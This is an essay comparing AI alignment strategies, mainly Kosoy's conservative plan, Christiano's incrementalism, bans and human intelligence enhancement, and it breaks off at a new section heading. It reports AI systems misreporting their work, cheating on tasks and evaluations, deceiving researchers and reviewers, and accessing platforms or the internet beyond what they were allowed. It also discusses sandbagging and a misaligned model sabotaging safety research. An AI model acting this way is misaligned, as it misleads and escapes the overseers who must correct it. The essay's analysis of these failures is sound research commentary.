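In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that he found two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, much less well aligned than Anthropic's published reports had led him to expect. When he used them for long, difficult tasks, they oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and often cheated on the hardest tasks without making this clear. He acknowledges that his use is unusual, and he sees about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year. But he thinks similar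 faults will very likely persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

In the summer of 2026, test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems also accessed outside organisations' platforms without permission. Christiano's supporters can fairly say that developers learn from failures like these, since people noticed them and recovered. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, draws a more cautious lesson from the misaligned behaviour seen up to late 2025. He thinks that current models are mostly well aligned and that the bad behaviour so far has been easy to recognise, so developers have had little practice at finding misalignment in a system that hides it well.

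Kosoy's criticism of how companies measure alignment is now much weaker, because they no longer use only the economic test. But her criticism of the plan itself is somewhat stronger, because the loop requires measurement to improve at least as fast as the systems do, and an important part of measurement got worse with OpenAI's last two flagship releases.

### Progress may jump

The loop works best if each new system differs only slightly from the last. Kosoy expects some innovations to change AI designs too much for existing alignment methods to apply. Developers would then be stuck in steps 2 and 3 for a long time, and the new design might leak in the meantime. Other innovations might make AI much more capable and open a gap between the best AI and the best aligned AI. A large enough gap could let an unaligned system overpower everyone else, and careless groups could widen a smaller one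 before careful groups caught up. She did not separate the plan from company practice on this point, because companies had endorsed the strategy for only a few years and had met few large surprises.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely such jumps are. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains in capability, partly by analogy with the evolution of humans from other primates. Christiano thinks that he applies the analogy poorly, and gives several reasons to expect gradual progress:

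- Training rewards systems for impressive results, so it works against any system that hides its abilities. Before one can design molecular machines, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive.
- AI systems will probably improve AI in the way human researchers do, and they will get better at it gradually. He sees no special threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself".
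- Developers keep training systems as they become more intelligent, so nothing in current methods requires a sudden transfer from weak systems to strong ones.

Kosoy disputes the first two points. A system might learn in a field with plenty of data and then work in one with little, where it could fail on purpose despite being able to succeed. She also has theoretical reasons to think that self-improvement is special, and that AI systems could become very good at it before they match people at most other things.

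Kosoy makes this precise by adapting a model of Christiano's. In his model, AI capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, because better AI speeds up the research that improves it. The resulting curve is a hyperbola, which rises smoothly but reaches infinity at a finite date. Kosoy suggests there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed for self-improvement. Actual capability follows whichever curve is higher.

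Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *t* years the ordinary approach gives a capability of 10/(20 − *t*) and the self-improving approach gives 1/(11 − *t*). At the start they give 0.5 and 0.09, so nobody uses the second. After nine years the ordinary approach is still ahead, at 0.91 against 0.5, and a forecaster who extends its curve would predict an explosion in another eleven years. But in year 10 both curves reach 1. The growth rate of capability then rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 a year, though capability itself does not jump, and the explosion comes in year 11 instead of year 20.

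So far the evidence mostly favours Christiano. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch did find that the best score began to grow almost twice as fast earlier that year, but it has risen at a nearly constant rate since then, through several generations of models and large changes in how companies train them.

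A straight line so far doesn't rule out Kosoy's second curve, because an approach that is still behind doesn't affect the best score. One commenter on her review expected this pattern, with gradual progress until AI can do research on its own and then a jump to superintelligence within months. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public after rating it "High" for self-improvement on the company's risk scale, so the next few years should test this disagreement better than the last few did.

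Incrementalists hope to use each aligned model to oversee the next, slightly stronger one. Hubinger raised a related concern, arguing that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each new model and its overseer keeps widening. A commenter who had worked on Epoch's index replied that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of task that models can complete does grow exponentially, but the index rises in a straight line, which suggests a roughly constant gap. Neither measure was designed to show how hard it is for one model to oversee another.

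Even when AI capabilities rise steadily, they can outpace the safeguards. In August 2026, while the index was still following its usual trend, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the most serious on its scale. The company slowed training partly because its protections were not ready.

Some objections to incrementalism do not depend on jumps. In a comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky wrote that adjusting systems weak enough to be safe will not teach people how to align dangerous ones. Hubinger mainly fears that a misaligned model will sabotage safety research, which it could do without being powerful enough to take over the world. If developers used it to help build its successor, it could align the successor to its own goals and leave the takeover to a later model. A gradual rise in capability gives developers more chances to catch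 this, but catching it also depends on measurement.

### Can AI systems do the aligning?

Christiano's hope that AI will speed up alignment research has had an early test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to find training methods that correct known faults. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

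The team chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed methods, and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a separate program scored the results.

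Between three and five benchmarks defined success for each failure. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, would have closed half the gap. The team combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so an agent had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

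The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the failure. But the results did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. The agents needed several good tests of the same failure, which people had selected and checked.

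For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each on the same problem. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct contest. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, which made the human standard easy to beat. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

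A smaller experiment came closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. The experiment was limited, but it did show a weaker model helping to align a stronger one.

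The team confirmed that the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the team reported relied on cheating. The true rate may be higher, because another copy of Opus 4.8 had to confirm each case, and Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often miss cheating by other AI systems.

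The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check didn't flag these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

The study's main limitation is that all ten failures were already known and had public benchmarks. It is good evidence that step 2 of the loop can be fast and cheap for those failures, but it helps much less with step 3, where the worry is failures that nobody has a benchmark for. The team lists unknown failures among its main concerns, and it did not test whether the improvements survive extended further training on other tasks.

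It also warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Kosoy had made nearly the same point against Christiano in 2023, arguing that it may be much easier to specify a goal for AI research than for alignment research. If so, automated researchers would speed up capability more than alignment.

### Do companies follow the loop?

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that AI companies did not follow the incrementalist strategy at all, because they kept adding capabilities to products with known, unsolved problems. That claim is too strong given events in 2026.

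After the incidents that summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

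OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company following step 4. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The company gave Bloomberg a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization"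 or at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI said it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. But OpenAI released it with the fault still present, and after some of the company's monitoring had become less effective. If OpenAI had followed the loop strictly, it would have stayed in steps 2 and 3.

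The pauses were also short, and OpenAI's began after something had gone wrong, whereas in the loop a failed check is supposed to stop developers before that happens. Outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this.

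It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI was applying a test of alignment or Kosoy's economic test, because GPT-6.1 would have failed both. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. A model that customers liked and only safety researchers distrusted would be a better test of the companies' commitment. Holding back such a model would be expensive. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic was due to list its shares.

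## How does it compare with never building advanced AI, or enhancing human intelligence first?

The conservative strategy, human enhancement and indefinite postponement all begin with a halt to AI development. Under the conservative strategy, researchers use the time to develop a theory, while under human enhancement, biologists use it to produce people who are better able to solve the problem. Indefinite postponement has no further step. Supporters of all three could campaign for the same treaty and argue later about what should follow it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, propose this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer to "shake hands" with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI development, whatever that person thinks of enhancing human intelligence.

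### Never building it

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that indefinite postponement had few advocates, but proposals for bans are easier to find now. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent anyone from building it. In May 2026 MIRI described calls for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as widespread. However, people who support a ban may not want it to last forever.

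*AI Alignment Metastrategy* objects that if nobody ever builds transformative AI, nobody can use it to guard against unaligned AI. People would have to rely on ordinary defenses, presumably treaties, inspections and controls on computer chips. These would have to prevent unaligned AI from ever being built, because people would have nothing strong enough to disable it afterwards. Kosoy thinks creating such a defense system is probably much harder than solving alignment.

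A worldwide ban would be difficult partly because of how long it would have to be defended. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year (an invented number), it would have an 82% chance of surviving for 20 years, but only a 37% chance of surviving for a century. The real risk could fall as the ban became normal, or rise as computing became cheaper. The conservative strategy faces the same problem because its own halt needs the same treaties and inspections, though only until an aligned system can take over.

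Kosoy also objects that even a successful ban would give up the enormous value of transformative AI. One reply is to ban only superintelligence, as Andrea Miotti proposes to do worldwide in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). His non-profit, ControlAI, has drafted an American bill that would let other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness continue. This would preserve many of the benefits. But Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control, and AI might transform the economy well before that point. His ban could therefore permit transformative AI, which someone would still have to align.

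A more fundamental reply is that the benefits may not be available. One advocate of "restrained" AI points out that an aligned system serves somebody's goals. If those goals are open-ended, so that more is always better, the system has a reason to take control of as much as it can, and small differences between its goals and other people's become large ones. The goals might come from a few engineers in a hurry, a group that wants power, or whichever companies compete most ruthlessly. Even a worldwide democratic process might not produce a set of values everyone could accept. The advocate would therefore allow AI with limited goals, such as finding a cure for cancer, and forbid AI with open-ended ones, such as maximising profit.

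This is the best reply to Kosoy's point about lost value. Her own proposal, physicalist superimitation, shows why the worry is reasonable, since the AI system adopts a single user's goals. But the line between limited and open-ended goals is hard to draw. One reader asked whether a restrained system could write a detailed plan for maximising profit while another carried it out. Each would have a limited task, but together they would do what the rule forbids. The advocate also concedes that defending the world against one reckless system would probably take more restrained systems than aligned ones. And the argument does not really support postponing advanced AI indefinitely, because it supports building limited AI, which may itself be transformative.

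### "Back off and augment"

The human enhancement strategy is to halt AI, or at least any work that could advance its capabilities, then raise human intelligence and leave the rest to the enhanced people. Yudkowsky, who advocates it, objected when Kosoy described him as wanting to solve alignment on paper. He wrote that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", not "back off and solve it with a clever theory". He doesn't trust paper theories any more than he trusts experiments on weak systems.

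Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not yet good enough at telling a real solution from an apparent one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning how to make gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes, and sometimes need several failures before they give up a favourite theory, but with superintelligence the first failure might kill everyone.

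They take some hope from Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not. They could still make many mistakes, but would know how far to trust themselves in an unfamiliar field.

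This directly challenges the conservative strategy, because step 2 of Kosoy's plan ends when researchers have "high confidence" in their methods. If Yudkowsky is right, they could have that confidence and still be wrong. Kosoy relies on cautious tests to expose bad assumptions, but Yudkowsky doubts that safe tests can expose the ones that matter.

His own plan depends on judgement improving along with intelligence, which is uncertain. Einstein is an awkward example of this, since he also spent about three decades on a unified field theory that never worked.

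Kosoy asked Yudkowsky what enhanced people would do other than develop a theory or experiment on weak systems. He answered that they could do whatever they liked "once they're past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had guesses about a solution but would not share them, because he thought any group that needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". Another commenter thought this was a poor way to start a scientific field, because many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics but did useful work once someone had given them the basics.

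*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests more specifically that enhanced researchers might develop a theory of intelligence that works for alignment on the first try. This is very close to step 2 of the conservative strategy. On this account, the two plans differ more on whether unenhanced people can do the work than on what the work is.

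Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancing human intelligence the most promising option they know of, but they are very uncertain it would work, and they want humanity to pursue several paths that do not rely on AI. They are much firmer about halting advanced AI development. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so they could not win a race against AI companies.

MIRI's public statements have the same emphasis. *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, and says that an aggressive enough policy response could avert it. This condition leaves room for building superintelligence later, with better methods. *Announcing* (2026) reports that the institute published an article in The Hill urging the American government to lead a global halt to frontier development.

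MIRI would not be satisfied with a halt that exempted one project. In September 2025 it considered a world in which a single project, under tight international controls, did all frontier AI development, and judged that by far the most likely outcome was still that everyone would die. Kosoy's plan also keeps one programme going during a halt, and MIRI's warning would apply to it if the researchers mistakenly believed that their theory was ready.

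Enhancement could also reduce the danger in other ways. The book's website suggests that smarter people might design better treaties, and might speed up science and medicine enough to weaken the case for rushing towards superhuman AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a blog post by tsvibt (2025), makes a more general argument, known as the reversal test. It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is the weak point, because a less intelligent humanity might have taken centuries longer to invent AI. Some of the enhanced people might also go to work for AI companies, which is another reason the halt has to come first.

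### Could it be done in time?

Kosoy thinks that substantially raising adult intelligence is harder than solving alignment. She says she has a plan for alignment and is not sure that anyone has a serious plan for enhancement, so her comparison depends partly on her confidence in her own research. Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they are not experts in this area, reply that several biotechnology researchers have told them about promising near-term approaches.

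Genetic methods seem more tractable to Kosoy, but too slow. The simplest is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF test several embryos and choose one with a high genetic score. Suppose that genetic differences among a couple's embryos would give their adult IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the standard deviation of 15 on IQ tests. With a perfect test, the best of ten embryos would on average be about 11.5 points above the average for the couple's embryos. If the test's predictions correlated with the real differences at only 0.3, the expected gain would be about 3.5 points. Both gains are smaller than the gap between a good researcher and someone beyond Einstein.

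Stronger methods would repeat embryo selection or replace it. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, create new embryos from them, and select again, passing through several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born. Alternatively, they could edit many genes directly. Both approaches need techniques well beyond ordinary IVF, and the children would still have to grow up. A child born in 2030 would turn 25 in 2055, and might then need another decade or two to solve alignment. AI is advancing much faster. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, recounts how AI agents went from automating hours-long programming tasks in 2025 to hacking other companies by July 2026.

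Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but the evidence for it is thin. In its appeal to biotechnologists and funders, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reading list made up mostly of proposals and analyses. The list includes an argument that adults might edit genes in their own brains and some speculations about brain-computer interfaces. It also includes a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many genes at once, but that paper is about disease.

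One commenter on Kosoy's review thought that a small group could make measurable progress with non-invasive brain-computer interfaces within months, but warned that even strobe lights can cause seizures. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggested connecting the brain to a computer that could recall any fact and solve any mathematical problem. That would be useful, but Yudkowsky thinks researchers mainly lack the ability to recognise when they are wrong, and such a computer would not give them that. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* shows that some money is available for such work, so progress may come faster than the reading list suggests.

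Kosoy believes the necessary experiments on people are illegal in most countries and would be hard to legalise, especially under time pressure. The strength of this objection depends on the method. Choosing among embryos changes nobody's genes, whereas editing an embryo creates a person with alterations that could be passed on. In 2019 a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for producing the first gene-edited babies. Editing the brains of healthy adults would expose them to serious risks for a benefit nobody has demonstrated. A long halt to AI development would give lawmakers more time, but it would not settle whether such experiments are ethical.

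### Would enhanced people stay trustworthy?

Kosoy warns that by enhancing human intelligence, humanity might hand its future to "superintelligent psychopaths". Kosoy calls the human brain an undocumented mess of "spaghetti code", so a change that greatly raised intelligence might also change a person's values. Others might not easily detect this, partly because the person would have a reason to hide it. A comment on the *Overview* similarly argues that nobody knows how to raise intelligence while preserving values, in people or in machines.

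Yudkowsky and Soares think this danger is much smaller with humans, because modestly enhanced people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and people have some ability to tell who is kind. They would choose visibly altruistic candidates, enhance them slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives. They accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

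A commenter on Kosoy's post denied that ordinary humans are a safe starting point. The commenter argued that people cooperate mostly because they need wages and fear the police, and cited Stalin as an example of what can happen without those limits. Much more intelligent people could escape the limits, and their descendants might displace everyone else within a few generations. When a second commenter brought up embryo selection, the first agreed that a gain of one standard deviation would not cause this. The danger would begin when people were about twice as intelligent as the average detective and could reliably get away with crimes. The second commenter concluded that gains of a few standard deviations posed little danger, provided that the enhancement did not also alter values.

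That is reassuring about an average person who gains three standard deviations, or 45 points, and reaches an IQ of 145, since millions of people are already that intelligent. But a plan to surpass Einstein would start with people well above average. Someone who would otherwise have had an IQ of 160 would reach 205, and the critic had named 200 to 250 as the range where we would need evidence about how people behave. IQ is barely meaningful at that level, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the enhancement we have most reason to consider safe may be too small for Yudkowsky's purpose.

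Other commenters asked why people who distrust AI systems because nobody can analyse them should trust a vastly enhanced brain, which nobody can analyse either. One commenter replied that most people do care about others to some extent, whereas a language model may produce kind words for reasons unrelated to kindness. This is a good reason to prefer modest enhancement to an equally modest step in AI, but it weakens as the changes to the brain become more radical.

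Kosoy sees one clear advantage of enhancing human intelligence over incrementalism, since enhancement does not advance AI capabilities. She thinks it might make sense to pursue enhancement alongside the conservative strategy if it proves safe. Both could rely on the same halt to AI development, and enhanced researchers could later check or finish the theory. The table compares all four strategies.

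| Strategy | What people halt | Who or what solves alignment | What ends the halt | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | All other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible | Today's researchers, with a mathematical theory and cautious tests | An aligned AI defense system is ready | Someone outside the halt builds unaligned transformative AI first |
| Incrementalist | Only the next advance, while developers align the current system | Developers, increasingly with help from AI systems | The current system passes its checks | A misaligned system passes the checks, or rivals build on an advance before anyone can align it |
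| Indefinite postponement | Transformative AI | Nobody, since nobody builds the system | Nothing planned | The ban eventually breaks down; if it holds, people lose the benefits |
| Human enhancement | All AI work, or at least anything that advances capabilities | People with substantially enhanced intelligence | Enhanced people judge that they can build aligned AI | The halt breaks down before they are ready, or enhancement changes their values |

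## Can a mathematical theory of agents make AI safe?

Step 2 of the conservative strategy assumes that researchers can find a general theory of agents and that it will apply to AI systems people could build. AI researchers were arguing about both assumptions long before Kosoy named the strategy, mostly in connection with MIRI's work.

### The case for starting with theory

Kosoy gives her main reason in her review of Christiano. When developers train a system by trial and error, they reward good results, but the system may end up pursuing some other goal that happens to earn good results during training. Because nobody chose this goal, developers can't predict what the system will do afterwards. Kosoy thinks the danger grows as developers rely more on brute force. If they understood how agents work, they could design one around a goal they know how to specify. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*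 similarly argues that a reliable design requires theoretical knowledge of how to build agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

Kosoy also argues that experiments are much more useful to people who have a theory. Suppose an engineer builds a model of a bridge at one-tenth scale and finds that it stands. The model weighs a thousandth as much as the real bridge, but its beams have a hundredth of the cross-section, so each square centimetre carries only a tenth of the load. An engineer who did not know this would wrongly take the test as proof that the real bridge would stand.

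Kosoy thinks AI researchers do not yet know the equivalent rules for deep learning. Their informal arguments about how networks generalise often borrow from Solomonoff induction, which favours simple programs and is the basis of AIXI. But networks must be doing something else, because even simple, cut-down versions of Solomonoff induction need far too much computation. Solomonoff induction also fails to explain "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

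These are reasons to want a theory, but they don't show that one is possible. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy replies to doubters that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt. That is a good reason to try, but the reply doesn't include the odds of success or how long a civilization should keep trying.

### The rocket argument

Kosoy borrows another argument from Yudkowsky. If engineers overlook something in a rocket's design, the oversight is much more likely to blow up the rocket than to save fuel, because only a narrow range of designs work and most changes fall outside it. Kosoy thinks a future in which people flourish is a narrow target too. Uncertainty about AI should therefore make people more worried, even if nobody can prove that any particular problem will be fatal.

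The strength of the argument depends on how narrow the target is. If ten unknown factors affect a design, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing no harm, the design has about a 35% chance of working. If the target is wider, so that each factor has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the design's chance of working rises to about 90%.

Christiano thinks an AI does not have to interpret human wishes exactly right, because the correct interpretation lies in a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. In his view, a system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they do not want it to kill them, and a system that is roughly right will ask when it is unsure.

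Yudkowsky has also used the rocket analogy to defend his pessimism. He grants that he must be wrong about something, but thinks it would be surprising if his error made alignment easier. One commenter objected that people who estimate the difficulty of a project often notice a problem and miss its solution. They might expect the heat of re-entry to destroy a spacecraft because they have not thought of heat-resistant tiles. A defender of the argument replied that engineers rarely solve a problem without noticing, and that developing tungsten filaments for light bulbs took decades of deliberate work. A third person thought alignment researchers had already found a comparable solution in methods that apply human feedback during the first and longest stage of a model's training.

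Another critic accepted the comparison and asked how much more it would cost to get the first launch right if a new rocket had twice the thrust of anything tested before. The critic suggested that an extra 10% would be manageable.

Yudkowsky's critics are right about forecasts, since people can easily overestimate how hard a problem is. But a mistake in a design usually makes it worse, so the rocket argument is a good reason to distrust any powerful system that nobody can test safely.

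A system based on a theory can also have unknown factors, because the theory may contain a false assumption. Yudkowsky accepts this and does not expect solutions on paper to work either. Kosoy's argument also depends on a theory leaving fewer unknown factors than trial and error does and making the remaining ones easier to find.

### Going slowly and relying on mathematics

A commenter on Kosoy's post made the most direct criticism of the strategy, arguing that Kosoy had joined two separate choices, taking longer and using mathematics as the main route to alignment. To the commenter, the second choice seemed to rest on intuition alone. The commenter doubted that anyone could "math all the way from atoms to human values" in a form that a programmer could use, or that a precise definition of agency would do much to make a real system behave well. Machine learning, computer science and psychology,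 which use mathematics but do not depend heavily on proofs, looked more useful to the commenter.

Another reader asked whether the lower rigour of those fields shows that researchers can make AI safe without more proofs, or that the fields are too immature to make AI safe. The critic conceded that the habits of other fields do not settle the matter, but maintained that supporters of mathematics had only "loose intuitions and preferences" on their side.

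The critic also argued that less rigorous methods probably have better odds than the mathematical route, because Yudkowsky, who originated many of the arguments for mathematics, now gives that route less than a 1% chance. This misstates Yudkowsky's position, because he recommends enhancing human intelligence instead of doing better mathematics. The critic also compares Yudkowsky's estimate for mathematics with an optimist's estimate for the less rigorous methods, which is unfair because Yudkowsky is pessimistic about those methods too.

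But the critic is right that whether to halt and whether to rely on mathematics are separate choices. During a halt, researchers could spend 20 years studying existing models with interpretability tools and careful experiments, and prove few theorems. Kosoy's own argument for stopping allows for this, since it relied on experiments with known algorithms as well as theory. A reader could therefore support step 1 of her strategy, the halt, and replace step 2, the mathematical theory. The main strategic reason to prefer mathematics is that theorems are harder for careless groups to exploit than working systems, which matters most if some groups don't comply with the halt.

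### The argument over MIRI's research

The dispute is at least ten years older than Kosoy's post. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, brought MIRI's leaders together for a conversation with two sceptics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

Yudkowsky said that a project would have to take safety seriously from the start, because he knew of no technique that could make a powerful system built from arbitrary parts safe afterwards. Steinhardt was not convinced. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers did, the later in development they could add the results. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

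Amodei asked about a vision system trained by statistical methods, whose workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put one into a safe AI, as long as it only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about the parts that let a system modify itself, because a single error there could permanently change the system's purpose.

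That compromise is hard to apply to present AI. Developers train one large network, whose beliefs and choices both come from the same training, rather than connecting a trained perception system to a carefully designed decision-maker.

The group also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky said that if every item in a barrel came from the same distribution, and 1,000 trials had gone well, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. He did not trust such figures once conditions changed, and he expected superintelligence to change many conditions at once. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared the task to writing software for a Mars rover, for which engineers combine statistical tests with proofs about some parts. Steinhardt replied that the rover works in an unusually simple environment, because "there's not that much stuff" in space. He did not want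 safety to rely entirely on formal proof, and Muehlhauser agreed that even the rover's engineers did not rely on it entirely.

Four years later Daniel Dewey assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, a large funder where he led the work on technical AI safety. MIRI called the research "highly reliable agent design" and aimed for a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

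Dewey agreed that existing formalisms such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave the research only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. Allowing for other work, he lowered the figure to about 10%.

His main reason was that he could not find a case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix its problems. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested to its staff that the research had little potential to reduce the risk. Finally, he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback.

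Nate Soares replied for MIRI that he did not expect anyone to prove an advanced system safe line by line. He wanted to prevent small early mistakes that cause serious problems later. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He named the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as models of useful basic theory.

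Dewey's preference for learning from people has held up well as a forecast, because companies went on to train their most capable systems on human writing and feedback. But his worry that the theory would not fit the first advanced systems is less serious for the conservative strategy. If other development stopped, researchers could choose a design that their theory covers, even if it took longer to build. The lack of a precedent is a bigger problem, because stopping other development would not provide one.

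Kosoy's agenda also differs from the one Dewey assessed. She wants guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware. She thinks much of MIRI's research went wrong by treating formal proof as a model of reasoning in general, whereas people mostly reason by experimenting and building models to explain the results.

*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum discussion of the assessment, includes an argument from Victoria Krakovna's blog that MIRI's research is useful because it depends on a combination of assumptions that no other group is exploring. Dewey similarly favoured funding some of it because few others would. These are sound reasons to include theory in a portfolio of projects, but the conservative strategy needs a stronger argument because it would have nearly everyone else stop while the theorists work.

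### Is intelligence like momentum?

Richard Ngo named the underlying disagreement "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo leaned towards the comparison with fitness, because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks looked messy to him.

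One reader defended the realists with an analogy from astronomy. Early theorists who assumed that planets follow a simple rule thought the rule was a circle. They were wrong, but the reader expected realists about rationality to succeed as astronomers eventually did, after drastic revisions. The analogy is less persuasive because it starts from a science in which the search for a simple rule is known to have worked. Ngo later changed his mind and came to hold a view very close to the one he had criticised.

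Even if intelligence is like fitness, a theory might still be useful. Population geneticists can calculate how quickly a gene will spread once they know how much it raises fitness, although they have no general formula for fitness itself.

Another participant said that giving up realism would barely change their opinion of MIRI's research. That makes sense, because people defend the research in two ways. Some say it clears up confusion about agents, which would help developers predict and fix faults even without exact equations. Others hope for a theory precise enough to build an agent that people understand. Someone who rejects realism can accept the first defence, but step 2 of Kosoy's plan requires the precise theory.

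### From a theorem to a neural network

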